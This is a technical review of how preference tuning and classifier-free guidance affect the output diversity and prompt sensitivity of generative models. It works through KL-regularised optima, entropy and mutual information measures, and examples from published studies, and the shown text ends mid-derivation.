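# Preference Optimisation, Output Entropy and Input Sensitivity in Generative Models

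## What is being asked, and how it is measured

Generative models are neural networks that produce text, images or video in response to a prompt. Developers first pretrain them to imitate a very large body of existing material. They then apply *preference tuning* to most products, training them further to raise the probability of outputs that people, or a model of their judgement, prefer. Preference tuning is one kind of *reward tuning*, which trains toward any score, including an automatic check that an answer is correct. Tuned models often produce less varied outputs than the models they started from. Some observations suggest that they also react more strongly to small changes in the prompt. The question is whether the two effects are related.

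Suppose someone samples twenty images for "a cup left of an umbrella" and twenty for "a cup right of an umbrella" from an image model before tuning, then does the same after tuning. Spread is how much the images within each set vary, including in the cup, the background and sometimes the side the cup is on. Distance is how much the "left" set differs from the "right" set. Spread and distance are separate quantities. A tuned model could draw the same red cup on the same white table every time and always put it on the correct side. It could also draw that same cup on the left whatever the prompt asks for. The spread has collapsed in both cases, but the distance is as large as it can be in the first and zero in the second.

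### From a prompt and noise to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything generated so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random.

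Most image and video models start from noise. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds random noise to real images step by step. The usual scheme for flow models, which are closely related, blends a real image $x_0$ with pure noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and trains the network to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from the blend (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-GRPO*). To generate an image, the sampler starts at pure noise and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$ in small steps, with the prompt as an extra input at each one. (Some papers, including *OP-GRPO* (2026), reverse the direction of $t$.) Only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt give the same image. A researcher can therefore hold the noise fixed, change one word of the prompt and see how the image changes.

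### Three ways to tune

The oldest of the three methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out its usual stages. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good demonstrations, and the result serves as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People then compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model $r$, learns to predict their choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(c,y_1)-r(c,y_2))$, where $c$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the last stage the model $\pi$ trains to maximise

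$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(c,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\big).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, which penalises departure from the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ permits a larger departure. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is there to keep the model's outputs in the range where the reward model is still accurate, and to preserve variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers.

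Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same objective without training a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, which lets them rewrite the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two outputs for one prompt compete. What remains is an ordinary classification loss on the pairs,

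$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid c)}\right),$$

with $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each update pushes the first up and the second down, harder when the model currently ranks them the wrong way round. DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, so the model does not have to generate anything during training.

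Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does generate. In the generic loop for flow models in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model produces a group of outputs for one prompt from different starting noises, a reward function scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. If four images of the cup score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their "advantages" are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less so, with a cap on how much any one update can gain. If all four score the same there is nothing to learn from. (Flow models need extra randomness during training for this to work, which Liu and colleagues supply by adding noise at each sampling step.)

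All three methods compare outputs for the *same* prompt, never a "left" image with a "right" image. They can therefore change how the model responds to those words only indirectly, through the reward ranking the same pictures differently under the two prompts. The reward also scores each output separately, regardless of whether the other nineteen images look alike, and in the objective above only the KL penalty discourages sameness.

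### Entropy, information and sensitivity

Call the prompt $C$ and the output $Y$. More generally $C$ is the *condition*, everything the model receives before it generates, which may include an image, a system message or a stated perspective. *Within-prompt entropy* is

$$H(Y\mid C) = -\sum_c p(c)\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log_2 p(y\mid c),$$

the average spread of outputs when the same prompt runs many times. Eight equally likely outputs give three bits. $H(Y)$ is the same calculation on the outputs of all prompts pooled together. The difference between them is the mutual information, the number of bits that an output carries about which prompt produced it:

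$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C).$$

In this equation, the change in $I(C;Y)$ equals the change in $H(Y)$ minus the change in $H(Y\mid C)$. Information therefore rises when within-prompt entropy falls by more than pooled entropy does, and it falls when the reverse is true. The equation implies that less variety means more dependence on the prompt only if $H(Y)$ stays constant.

In the cup and umbrella example, suppose the two prompts are equally common, each image has one of eight equally likely styles, and the only other thing that varies is which side the cup is on.

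| Model | $H(Y\mid C)$ | $H(Y)$ | $I(C;Y)$ | Total variation, left vs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning: eight styles, correct side 75% of the time | 3.81 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Eight styles, side always correct | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One style, correct side 75% of the time | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| One style, side always correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One style, cup always on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

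Every tuned model in the table has lower within-prompt entropy than it had before tuning. In the third row, the entropy drops by three bits and the information does not change.

Mutual information averages over a whole collection of prompts, so it is a poor guide to the effect of small edits. A model that draws cats for "cat" and cars for "car" will score well even if changing "left" to "right" has no effect on its output. *Input sensitivity* is how far the distribution of outputs moves when the condition changes slightly. It can be measured by total variation (TV), $\tfrac12\sum_y |p(y\mid c)-p(y\mid c')|$, which is the table's last column. Someone who sees one image and has to guess which of two equally likely prompts produced it can be right at most $(1+\text{TV})/2$ of the time. Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 once the two sets of outputs stop overlapping. KL divergence, the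 other common choice, has no upper limit and becomes infinite if an output is possible under one prompt but impossible under the other. Neither measure reflects how *different* the outputs are, so moving a cup by one pixel counts as much as replacing it with a horse.

None of these formulas distinguishes wanted from unwanted changes in the output. Two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "left of" versus "right of", form a *minimal pair*. In this example the output should change, which is *wanted sensitivity*. In the test prompts from *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), a multiple-choice question follows the sentence "You are a very helpful AI assistant", and the variants replace "helpful" with "useful", "smart" or "friendly". The right answer stays the same, so any change in the output is *unwanted sensitivity*. The order in which a prompt lists its options can also cause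 unwanted sensitivity, so the experiments in *Style over Story* (2025) shuffle the options between runs. Mutual information includes both kinds of sensitivity, and only the choice of prompts can separate them.

### What researchers compute in practice

There are too many possible images or paragraphs to sum over, so researchers work from samples. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew sixteen outputs for each of 500 prompts. They measured variety within each prompt's sixteen outputs and across a set with one output from each prompt, the practical counterparts of $H(Y\mid C)$ and $H(Y)$. On summarisation, RLHF greatly reduced variety within prompts but only slightly reduced it across prompts. This suggests that mutual information rose, but does not establish it. The scores (distinct word sequences, distances between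 sentence embeddings, contradictions between samples) are not entropies, so the difference between them is not mutual information.

An entropy figure depends on the sampler as well as the model, so comparisons across papers need some care. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) again uses sixteen samples at temperature 1.0 for its diversity tests, but runs its other evaluations at 0.7.

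For text, *semantic entropy* groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and takes the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It doesn't capture differences of tone and structure, and it depends on the model used to judge sameness of meaning. It also works poorly for long answers, because two essays rarely mean exactly the same thing. Other text measures have trouble with length too. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity on instruction following, and suspected this was because their metrics suit short outputs.

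The *Vendi score* works for any medium. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between all pairs of $n$ samples, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$. The result behaves like an effective number of distinct items. Twenty identical images score 1, and twenty with nothing in common score 20. Its weakness is that it depends on the similarity function. If moving the cup from one side to the other hardly changes the similarities, the score will hardly change either.

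When the score is computed on outputs from many prompts, it also mixes the variety that comes from the prompts with the variety that the model adds. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two sets of dog-and-bird pictures from the image model DALL·E 3. The first set has many breeds, generated from similar prompts. The second has the same dog and bird in many scenes, which the prompts specified. The second set gets the higher plain score, but the first gets the higher conditional score. The method splits the plain score into two factors, one for each term of the identity above, so it is the closest method in use to measuring both quantities at once. However, it needs many samples, and the paper had to introduce an approximation to make it practical at scale.

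*Pairwise image distance* is a cruder measure, the average distance between the embeddings of images generated from one prompt. Two tight clusters far apart can score as high as an even spread, so a model that alternates between two stock pictures may look varied. Averaging the distances between images from different prompts gives a rough measure of input sensitivity, after subtracting the average distance between two batches from the same prompt.

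*Paraphrase variance* measures unwanted sensitivity as the amount a model's answers vary when it is given one question in several wordings. A model that gives the same reply to everything gets a perfect score. With one sample per wording, some of the variation is random sampling noise, so a tuned model with low within-prompt entropy will look steadier even if its distribution moves exactly as far as it did before tuning. Taking the most likely answer each time removes that noise, but a trivial rewording can then flip a near-tie while the probabilities barely move.

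### Mode collapse, 2022 and after

The worry about variety predates most of these measurements. In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a collection of odd behaviours in text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time, often with over 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the base model chose almost uniformly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent.

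The post also includes an early observation of input sensitivity. Slight changes to the random-number prompt usually didn't change the tuned model's top choice, which is what a user mostly sees, but they could reorder the rest. The base model's probabilities hardly moved. The tuned model was therefore less varied than the base model and, in the lower ranks of its distribution, more sensitive to changes that should not matter.

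janus had assumed that RLHF was responsible. It wasn't, or not directly. The correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), came within two weeks, and commenters there identified the actual method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that raters had given top marks. Those samples came mostly from earlier tuned models, so the habits may have been inherited.

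In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023), compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not show the fixation on 97, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of all. A commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure, and pointed to an anecdote that janus had from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model there that was overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment and steered every story to a wedding party. Such a model can word each sentence in many ways and still always end at a wedding. Dissimilar prompts led text-davinci-002 to different stock answers, so its outputs still carried information about the prompt. The other model steered to a wedding whatever the prompt, so its pooled entropy fell too, a difference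 that the table above captures.

I think the objection about measurement was right, and later work took it up.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes token-level from output-level diversity in its abstract and reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect these differently. Researchers also no longer attribute the loss of diversity to RLHF alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows experimentally that supervised tuning raises or lowers diversity toward that of its training data, depending on the model's starting diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows thirteen versions of the open model Olmo 3 through successive stages of tuning and finds that the same method causes different losses of diversity depending on the earlier training data.

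## What the KL-regularised objective predicts

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate what perfect training would do to a model's variety and to its reaction to the prompt. For a single prompt $c$, the objective rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(c,y)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(c)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid c)\big),$$

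$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(c)}$$

and $Z(c)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training cannot change $Z(c)$. The KL divergence on the right is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. As the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests, this has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

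### The log-odds identity

Take two outputs, A and B. The log-odds of A against B is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is zero when they are equally likely and about 4 when A is 98% likely and B 2%. In the ratio, $Z(c)$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid c)}{\pi^*(B\mid c)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid c)}+\frac{r(c,A)-r(c,B)}{\beta}.$$

Write $L$ for the log-odds and $g(c)=r(c,A)-r(c,B)$ for the reward gap. Subtracting the same equation for a second prompt $c'$ gives

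$$L^*(c)-L^*(c')=L_{\text{ref}}(c)-L_{\text{ref}}(c')+\frac{g(c)-g(c')}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the effect of changing the prompt on the tuned model's log-odds. If the reward gap is the same under both prompts, the last term is zero and tuning leaves this effect unchanged, however small $\beta$ is. Tuning can therefore amplify the effect only where the reward gap changes with the prompt.

Where the gap does change, dividing by a small $\beta$ can greatly magnify the change. The image-tuning method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses $\beta=0.01$ for generating images from text and 0.02 for editing them. At 0.01, if the reward model's gap differs by 0.05 between two wordings of the same request, the log-odds differ by 5, enough to take the probability of A from 8% to 92%. The identity holds whether the gap changes for a good reason or because the reward model is slightly inconsistent,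 so both wanted and unwanted sensitivity can grow.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B are the only possible outputs, and two prompts, $c$ and $c'$, are equally common. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.55 under $c$ and 0.45 under $c'$, and $\beta=0.25$. In the first case, the reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B under both prompts. In the second, it is 1 higher under $c$ and 1 lower under $c'$. Entropy and information are in bits.

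| Model | A under $c$ | A under $c'$ | Difference | $H(Y\mid C)$ | $I(C;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Gap +1 under both prompts | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.0005 |
| Gap +1 under $c$, −1 under $c'$ | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Entropy falls steeply in both cases, but the difference between the prompts shrinks fourteenfold in one and grows almost tenfold in the other.

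With the constant gap, the prompts still differ by 0.40 in log-odds, as they did before tuning. The difference in probability shrinks because a small change in log-odds changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that change. That factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.015 at $p=0.985$.

A constant reward gap does not always make the outputs for different prompts more alike. Suppose the reference model puts a beach in half of its pictures for "a holiday" and in one in 10,000 for "an office". A reward that is 1 higher for beaches on every prompt raises these shares to 98% and 0.5%. Average entropy falls, but the difference between the prompts nearly doubles. This can happen when the reference model already produces very different outputs for the two prompts, which it rarely does for minimal pairs it handles poorly.

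Entropy need not fall either. As $1/\beta$ increases, the entropy of $\pi^*$ changes at a rate of $-\text{Cov}(r,\log\pi^*)$, so it falls when likelier outputs also tend to have higher rewards. If the reward favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces, entropy rises at first. In the example above, a constant reward gap of 1 would raise an output's probability from 2% to 53%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If each prompt has a single best output, entropy goes to zero, and the total variation distance between the output distributions for two prompts goes to 0 if they share the same best output and to 1 if they do not.

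### Sharpening without a new preference

Tuning can also make a model more confident in what it already favours. Suppose the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, $r=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)$. With $\beta=0.25$, the optimum is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}^5$, rescaled to add up to one, and every log-odds is five times what it was. (Classifier-free guidance, which has its own section, corresponds to a related reward.)

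Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for A under the two prompts become about 0.73 and 0.27, so the difference grows from 0.10 to 0.46. But 0.9 and 0.8, which are also 0.10 apart, become 0.99998 and 0.999. Sharpening makes a model more sensitive near a tie and less sensitive where both prompts already clearly favour the same output. This effect doesn't depend on whether the output should change, so if a paraphrase happens to change which output is slightly favoured, sharpening makes the difference visible.

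### How narrow the optimum is at ordinary settings

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the log-odds identity to argue that lost variety is often the correct solution of the objective rather than a failure of training. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, then at $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring output $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than $10^{43}$.

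Their other argument concerns tasks such as mathematics, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. Because two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its reference value for every $\beta$. The objective therefore never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. For the same reason, the log-odds between equally rewarded answers are exactly as sensitive to the prompt as they were in the reference model.

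The paper's title overstates its result, since the optimum can cover several good outputs at a suitable $\beta$. In one of the paper's toy examples, a familiar output has a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one has a reward of 1.0, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. They are equally likely at $\beta\approx0.132$. The familiar output is more likely above that value, and the less familiar one is more likely below it. A small change in the prompt would have the most effect on which output is chosen near that value, where their probabilities are almost equal.

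*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues but concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output with some probability under the reference model keeps some under the optimum. Both results are correct, but no user will ever sample an output with a probability of $10^{-43}$, so in practice the optimum at small $\beta$ has collapsed.

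GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the reward of every output above a quality threshold to cancel differences in reference probability. The optimum then spreads evenly over all of these outputs, which would increase variety. If the same outputs pass the threshold under two paraphrases of a prompt, the choice among them no longer depends on the wording, so unwanted sensitivity would also fall.

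Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from human disagreement. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefers one output to another, the usual reward model learns a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimum gives the first output a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first output and the reference model gives both equal probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the top of the 0.01 to 0.1 range they describe as usual, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so the tuned model produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

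They add that a tuned model would settle on one of two synonyms even if people had no strong preference between them. Whether it would depends on $\beta$ and on how weak the preference is. If raters split 52 to 48, the favoured word would appear 69% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.97% at $\beta=0.01$. If they were exactly tied, the tuned model would use the two words in the same proportions as the reference model.

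The formula also predicts how the tuned model responds when raters' preferences change with the prompt. If 55% of raters prefer A under $c$ and 45% do under $c'$, the tuned probabilities of A at $\beta=0.1$ are 88% and 12%. If support falls from 80% to 70%, a change of the same size, the probability of A stays above 99.9%. The tuned model behaves roughly like a majority vote, changing sharply when the majority changes and hardly at all otherwise. This sensitivity could be useful if the change in preferences reflects what people want, but some of the change may be noise. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement is thought to be random error.

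Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty itself, whereas Rafailov and colleagues described the penalty as a way to preserve variety. The disagreement is mostly about what to compare it with. Without any penalty, the optimum would contain only the top-scoring outputs. The penalty does add variety, but a single weight controls two things:

$$-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

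The KL penalty splits into two terms, both weighted by $\beta$. The first rewards entropy, and the second, a cross-entropy, penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ to let the model move further from the reference therefore also lowers the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy term its own weight $\alpha$. This divides the log-odds between any two outputs in the ordinary optimum by $\alpha/\beta$, which acts like a temperature applied to whole outputs instead of single tokens.

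In a comparison on very short stories about a doctor and a family member, the model tuned with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs, kept giving the doctor the same name. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but introduced strings of nonsense. Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha/\beta=2$ gave similar variety with much less nonsense.

The same setting would change both cases in the worked example. Where the reward favours A under both prompts, the difference between the prompts would rise from 0.007 to 0.021. Where the reward reverses, the difference would fall from 0.97 to 0.78, so restoring variety this way would also reduce some wanted sensitivity.

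### How much of a learned reward depends on the prompt

The effect of tuning on sensitivity depends on the reward, which one can write as

$$r(c,y)=b(c)+u(y)+v(c,y).$$

Here $b$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. The *prompt-independent reward* $u$ is higher for the same outputs whatever the prompt, for example longer answers or brighter pictures. Only the *prompt-dependent reward* $v$, which is higher for different outputs on different prompts, can make the reward gap between two outputs change with the prompt.

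A reward can be divided between $u$ and $v$ in more than one way. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, use binary search to find the prompt-independent gap $\Delta u$ between two responses for which $\sigma(\Delta r-\Delta u)$ averages one half across prompts. Subtracting this gap leaves neither response with an advantage on average.

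Averaging rewards across prompts can be misleading. In one example, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and zero elsewhere, while the other scores 1 on the remaining 99.9%. The first has a much higher average, even though the second wins almost every comparison.

Mao and colleagues took a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and replaced the prompts in two of its training datasets with other prompts from the same data. The reward gaps still centred on their original values, so most of the preference for those pairs seems to have come from the responses alone. They do not give an overall percentage, and they note that an additive split may not suit every reward model.

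One of their training experiments is close to a minimal-pair test. They took pairs of responses from a preference dataset and, for some pairs, added a copy with an extra sentence in the prompt asking for a response as long or as short as possible. They always chose the request that favoured the previously rejected response, so they reversed the label in the copy. A reward model could fit both labels only by using the prompt. With ordinary training, the model's prompt-independent part dominated and strongly favoured the originally rejected responses. The model averaged 46.4 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 52.0 for a model trained without the added pairs. Tuning a generator on such a reward would do little to make it respond correctly to the extra sentence.

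Reward models for mathematics also depend less on the question than one might expect. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to choose the best of several solutions, with and without the question in the model's input. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 64.4% without selection. Choosing the best of four solutions raised it to 66.2% with the question and 65.3% without it, so removing the question halved the gain. With sixteen solutions, the figures were 66.5% and 66.1%, so about four fifths of the gain remained without the question.

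The reward model's scores still depended on the question when it was present, since replacing its numbers with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did. A worked solution usually repeats much of the question, so deleting the question removes little information, whereas changing its numbers makes it contradict the solution.

The part of the score that depends only on the prompt, $b(c)$, does not affect the optimum, but it can be large. In *Poolwise* (2026), Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score replaced 23 to 50% of the selected responses without changing any ranking within a prompt.

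The effect depends on which outputs are competing, so I would not try to reduce these results to a single share for each part. If, in the worked example, $u$ favours A by 1, while $v$ favours A by 0.1 under $c$ and B by 0.1 under $c'$, the tuned probability of A is 0.990 under $c$ and 0.968 under $c'$. The difference between the prompts shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, even though the reward depends on the prompt in the right direction.

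Suppose A and B are two equally attractive pictures, one with the cup on the left and one with it on the right. Their values of $u$ cancel, so their rewards differ only through $v$. With $\beta=0.01$, the same small preference of 0.1 favours the correct side by a factor of about 20,000. A reward that is mostly about attractiveness can therefore remove variety in style and still make the model much better at putting the cup on the correct side.

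### Where training departs from the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. Equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged. Yet across a range of values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum does not explain this collapse unless the base model almost never produced a 2. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

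A possible explanation comes from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a simple model with one adjustable number per outcome, trained by gradient ascent on expected reward with no KL penalty. The log-odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

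where $a$ is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.2. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the likelier one receives the larger update and pulls ahead.

Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call collapse unavoidable even with equal rewards. If *every* outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and training does not change the policy. The drift requires some worse outcomes, such as the badly formatted answers in the integer task, and it slows as they disappear. A KL penalty opposes it. Still, the equation implies, as the optimum does not, that training can push the output distributions for two wordings of a prompt apart even when their rewards are identical. This can happen when the rewording puts a different correct answer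 ahead, because the leading correct answer under each prompt tends to gain probability. The effect resembles sharpening, and here the extra sensitivity is unwanted.

Because the drift takes time, the result depends on when training stops. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied a one-layer network that learned to find paths through a graph of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, its paths kept becoming less varied after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. Adding the penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in entropy because one trained for longer. Stopping early can also leave a model far short of the extreme odds that the formula gives at small $\beta$.

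The stated $\beta$ may not describe the penalty that training applies. Software estimates the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of its value can still give the wrong gradient. The version popularised by GRPO, a method that compares a group of outputs for one prompt, has a biased gradient and so does not optimise the intended objective. Another version adds the simplest estimator directly to the loss. Its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty does not consistently pull the model toward the reference model at any $\beta$, and some of the paper's training runs with this version became unstable.

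GRPO's division by the standard deviation also rescales the reward, so four images that score 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 get the same advantages as four that score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Tiny differences in reward, including inconsistencies between paraphrases, can therefore influence training as much as large ones.

The derivation also assumes that a model can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case where the network cannot reach the ideal one. Suppose it can either give varied answers that are correct 95% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model, or repeat one answer that is correct 99.9% of the time, at a divergence of 5. At $\beta=0.1$ the objective is higher for the varied answers (0.85 against 0.50), but at $\beta=0.01$ it is higher for the repeated answer (0.949 against 0.940). A small $\beta$ can therefore produce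 collapse even when the ideal distribution is varied, because a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety.

Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training it on a prompt that asks for the cup on the left also changes its output for the prompt that asks for the cup on the right, and the reward alone does not determine how. If the network's internal representations of the two prompts are similar, the first update may push both outputs toward the left, and only further training on the second prompt will separate them. If it already distinguishes the prompts well, what it learns from a few pairs may carry over to prompts not used in tuning. The later section on Stable Diffusion 3.5 examines this for images.

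## Classifier-free guidance, where both effects occur together

Sampling methods can also shift a model's outputs toward a reward without any tuning. *Classifier-free guidance*, which almost all text-to-image diffusion models use, does this by amplifying the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. In theory, it aims at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for a particular reward that depends on the prompt by construction. Guidance is therefore the clearest case in which one operation lowers output variety and raises sensitivity to the prompt.

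### The rule and its target

Ho and Salimans introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). Earlier guidance needed a separate classifier to recognise what a noisy image showed. Ho and Salimans instead train one network and replace the condition with an empty token for part of the training, so the network learns to predict images both with and without a condition.

To generate an image, the software runs the network twice at every step on the same noisy image $x_t$, once with the prompt $c$ and once with the empty token. Each prediction can be converted to a score, $s=\nabla_x\log p_t$, which points toward nearby images that are more probable at that noise level. The software combines the two scores,

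$$\tilde s = s(x_t) + w\,[\,s(x_t\mid c)-s(x_t)\,],$$

takes a small step using $\tilde s$, and repeats. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and $w=1$ is ordinary sampling with the prompt. Above 1, the sampler overshoots the prompted prediction, moving further away from the unprompted one. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, give the published settings as 7.5 for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. (Some papers use a scale that is lower by one.)

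At any single noise level, $\tilde s$ is the score of the distribution $p(x\mid c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w}$, rescaled to add up to one. Bayes' rule gives $p(x\mid c)/p(x)=p(c\mid x)/p(c)$, so

$$p_w(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w}\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)\,\exp\big((w-1)\log p(c\mid x)\big).$$

This has the form of the KL-regularised optimum, with the prompted model as the reference, $\log p(c\mid x)$ as the reward and $1/\beta=w-1$. A scale of 4.5 corresponds to $\beta\approx0.29$, and 7.5 to $\beta\approx0.15$. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) also describes the guided score as the conditional score plus $w-1$ times the gradient of an implicit classifier. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, instead takes the unprompted model as the reference, which gives the same target with $1/\beta=w$.

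The reward measures how well an output identifies its prompt. For any one image, the probabilities $p(c\mid x)$ add up to one across all prompts, so no image can score highly on every prompt. The reward also sets a lower limit on mutual information. For any model $\pi$ that produces outputs $Y$ from prompts $C$,

$$I_\pi(C;Y)\;\ge\;H(C)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log_2 p(c\mid y)],$$

so raising the average reward raises the least information that the outputs can carry about their prompts.

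The effect on small edits is even simpler. Let $L(c)$ be the log-odds of output A against output B with the prompt, and $L_0$ the log-odds without it. The target's log-odds are $wL(c)+(1-w)L_0$. When the prompt changes to $c'$, the $L_0$ terms cancel:

$$L_w(c)-L_w(c')=w\,[L(c)-L(c')].$$

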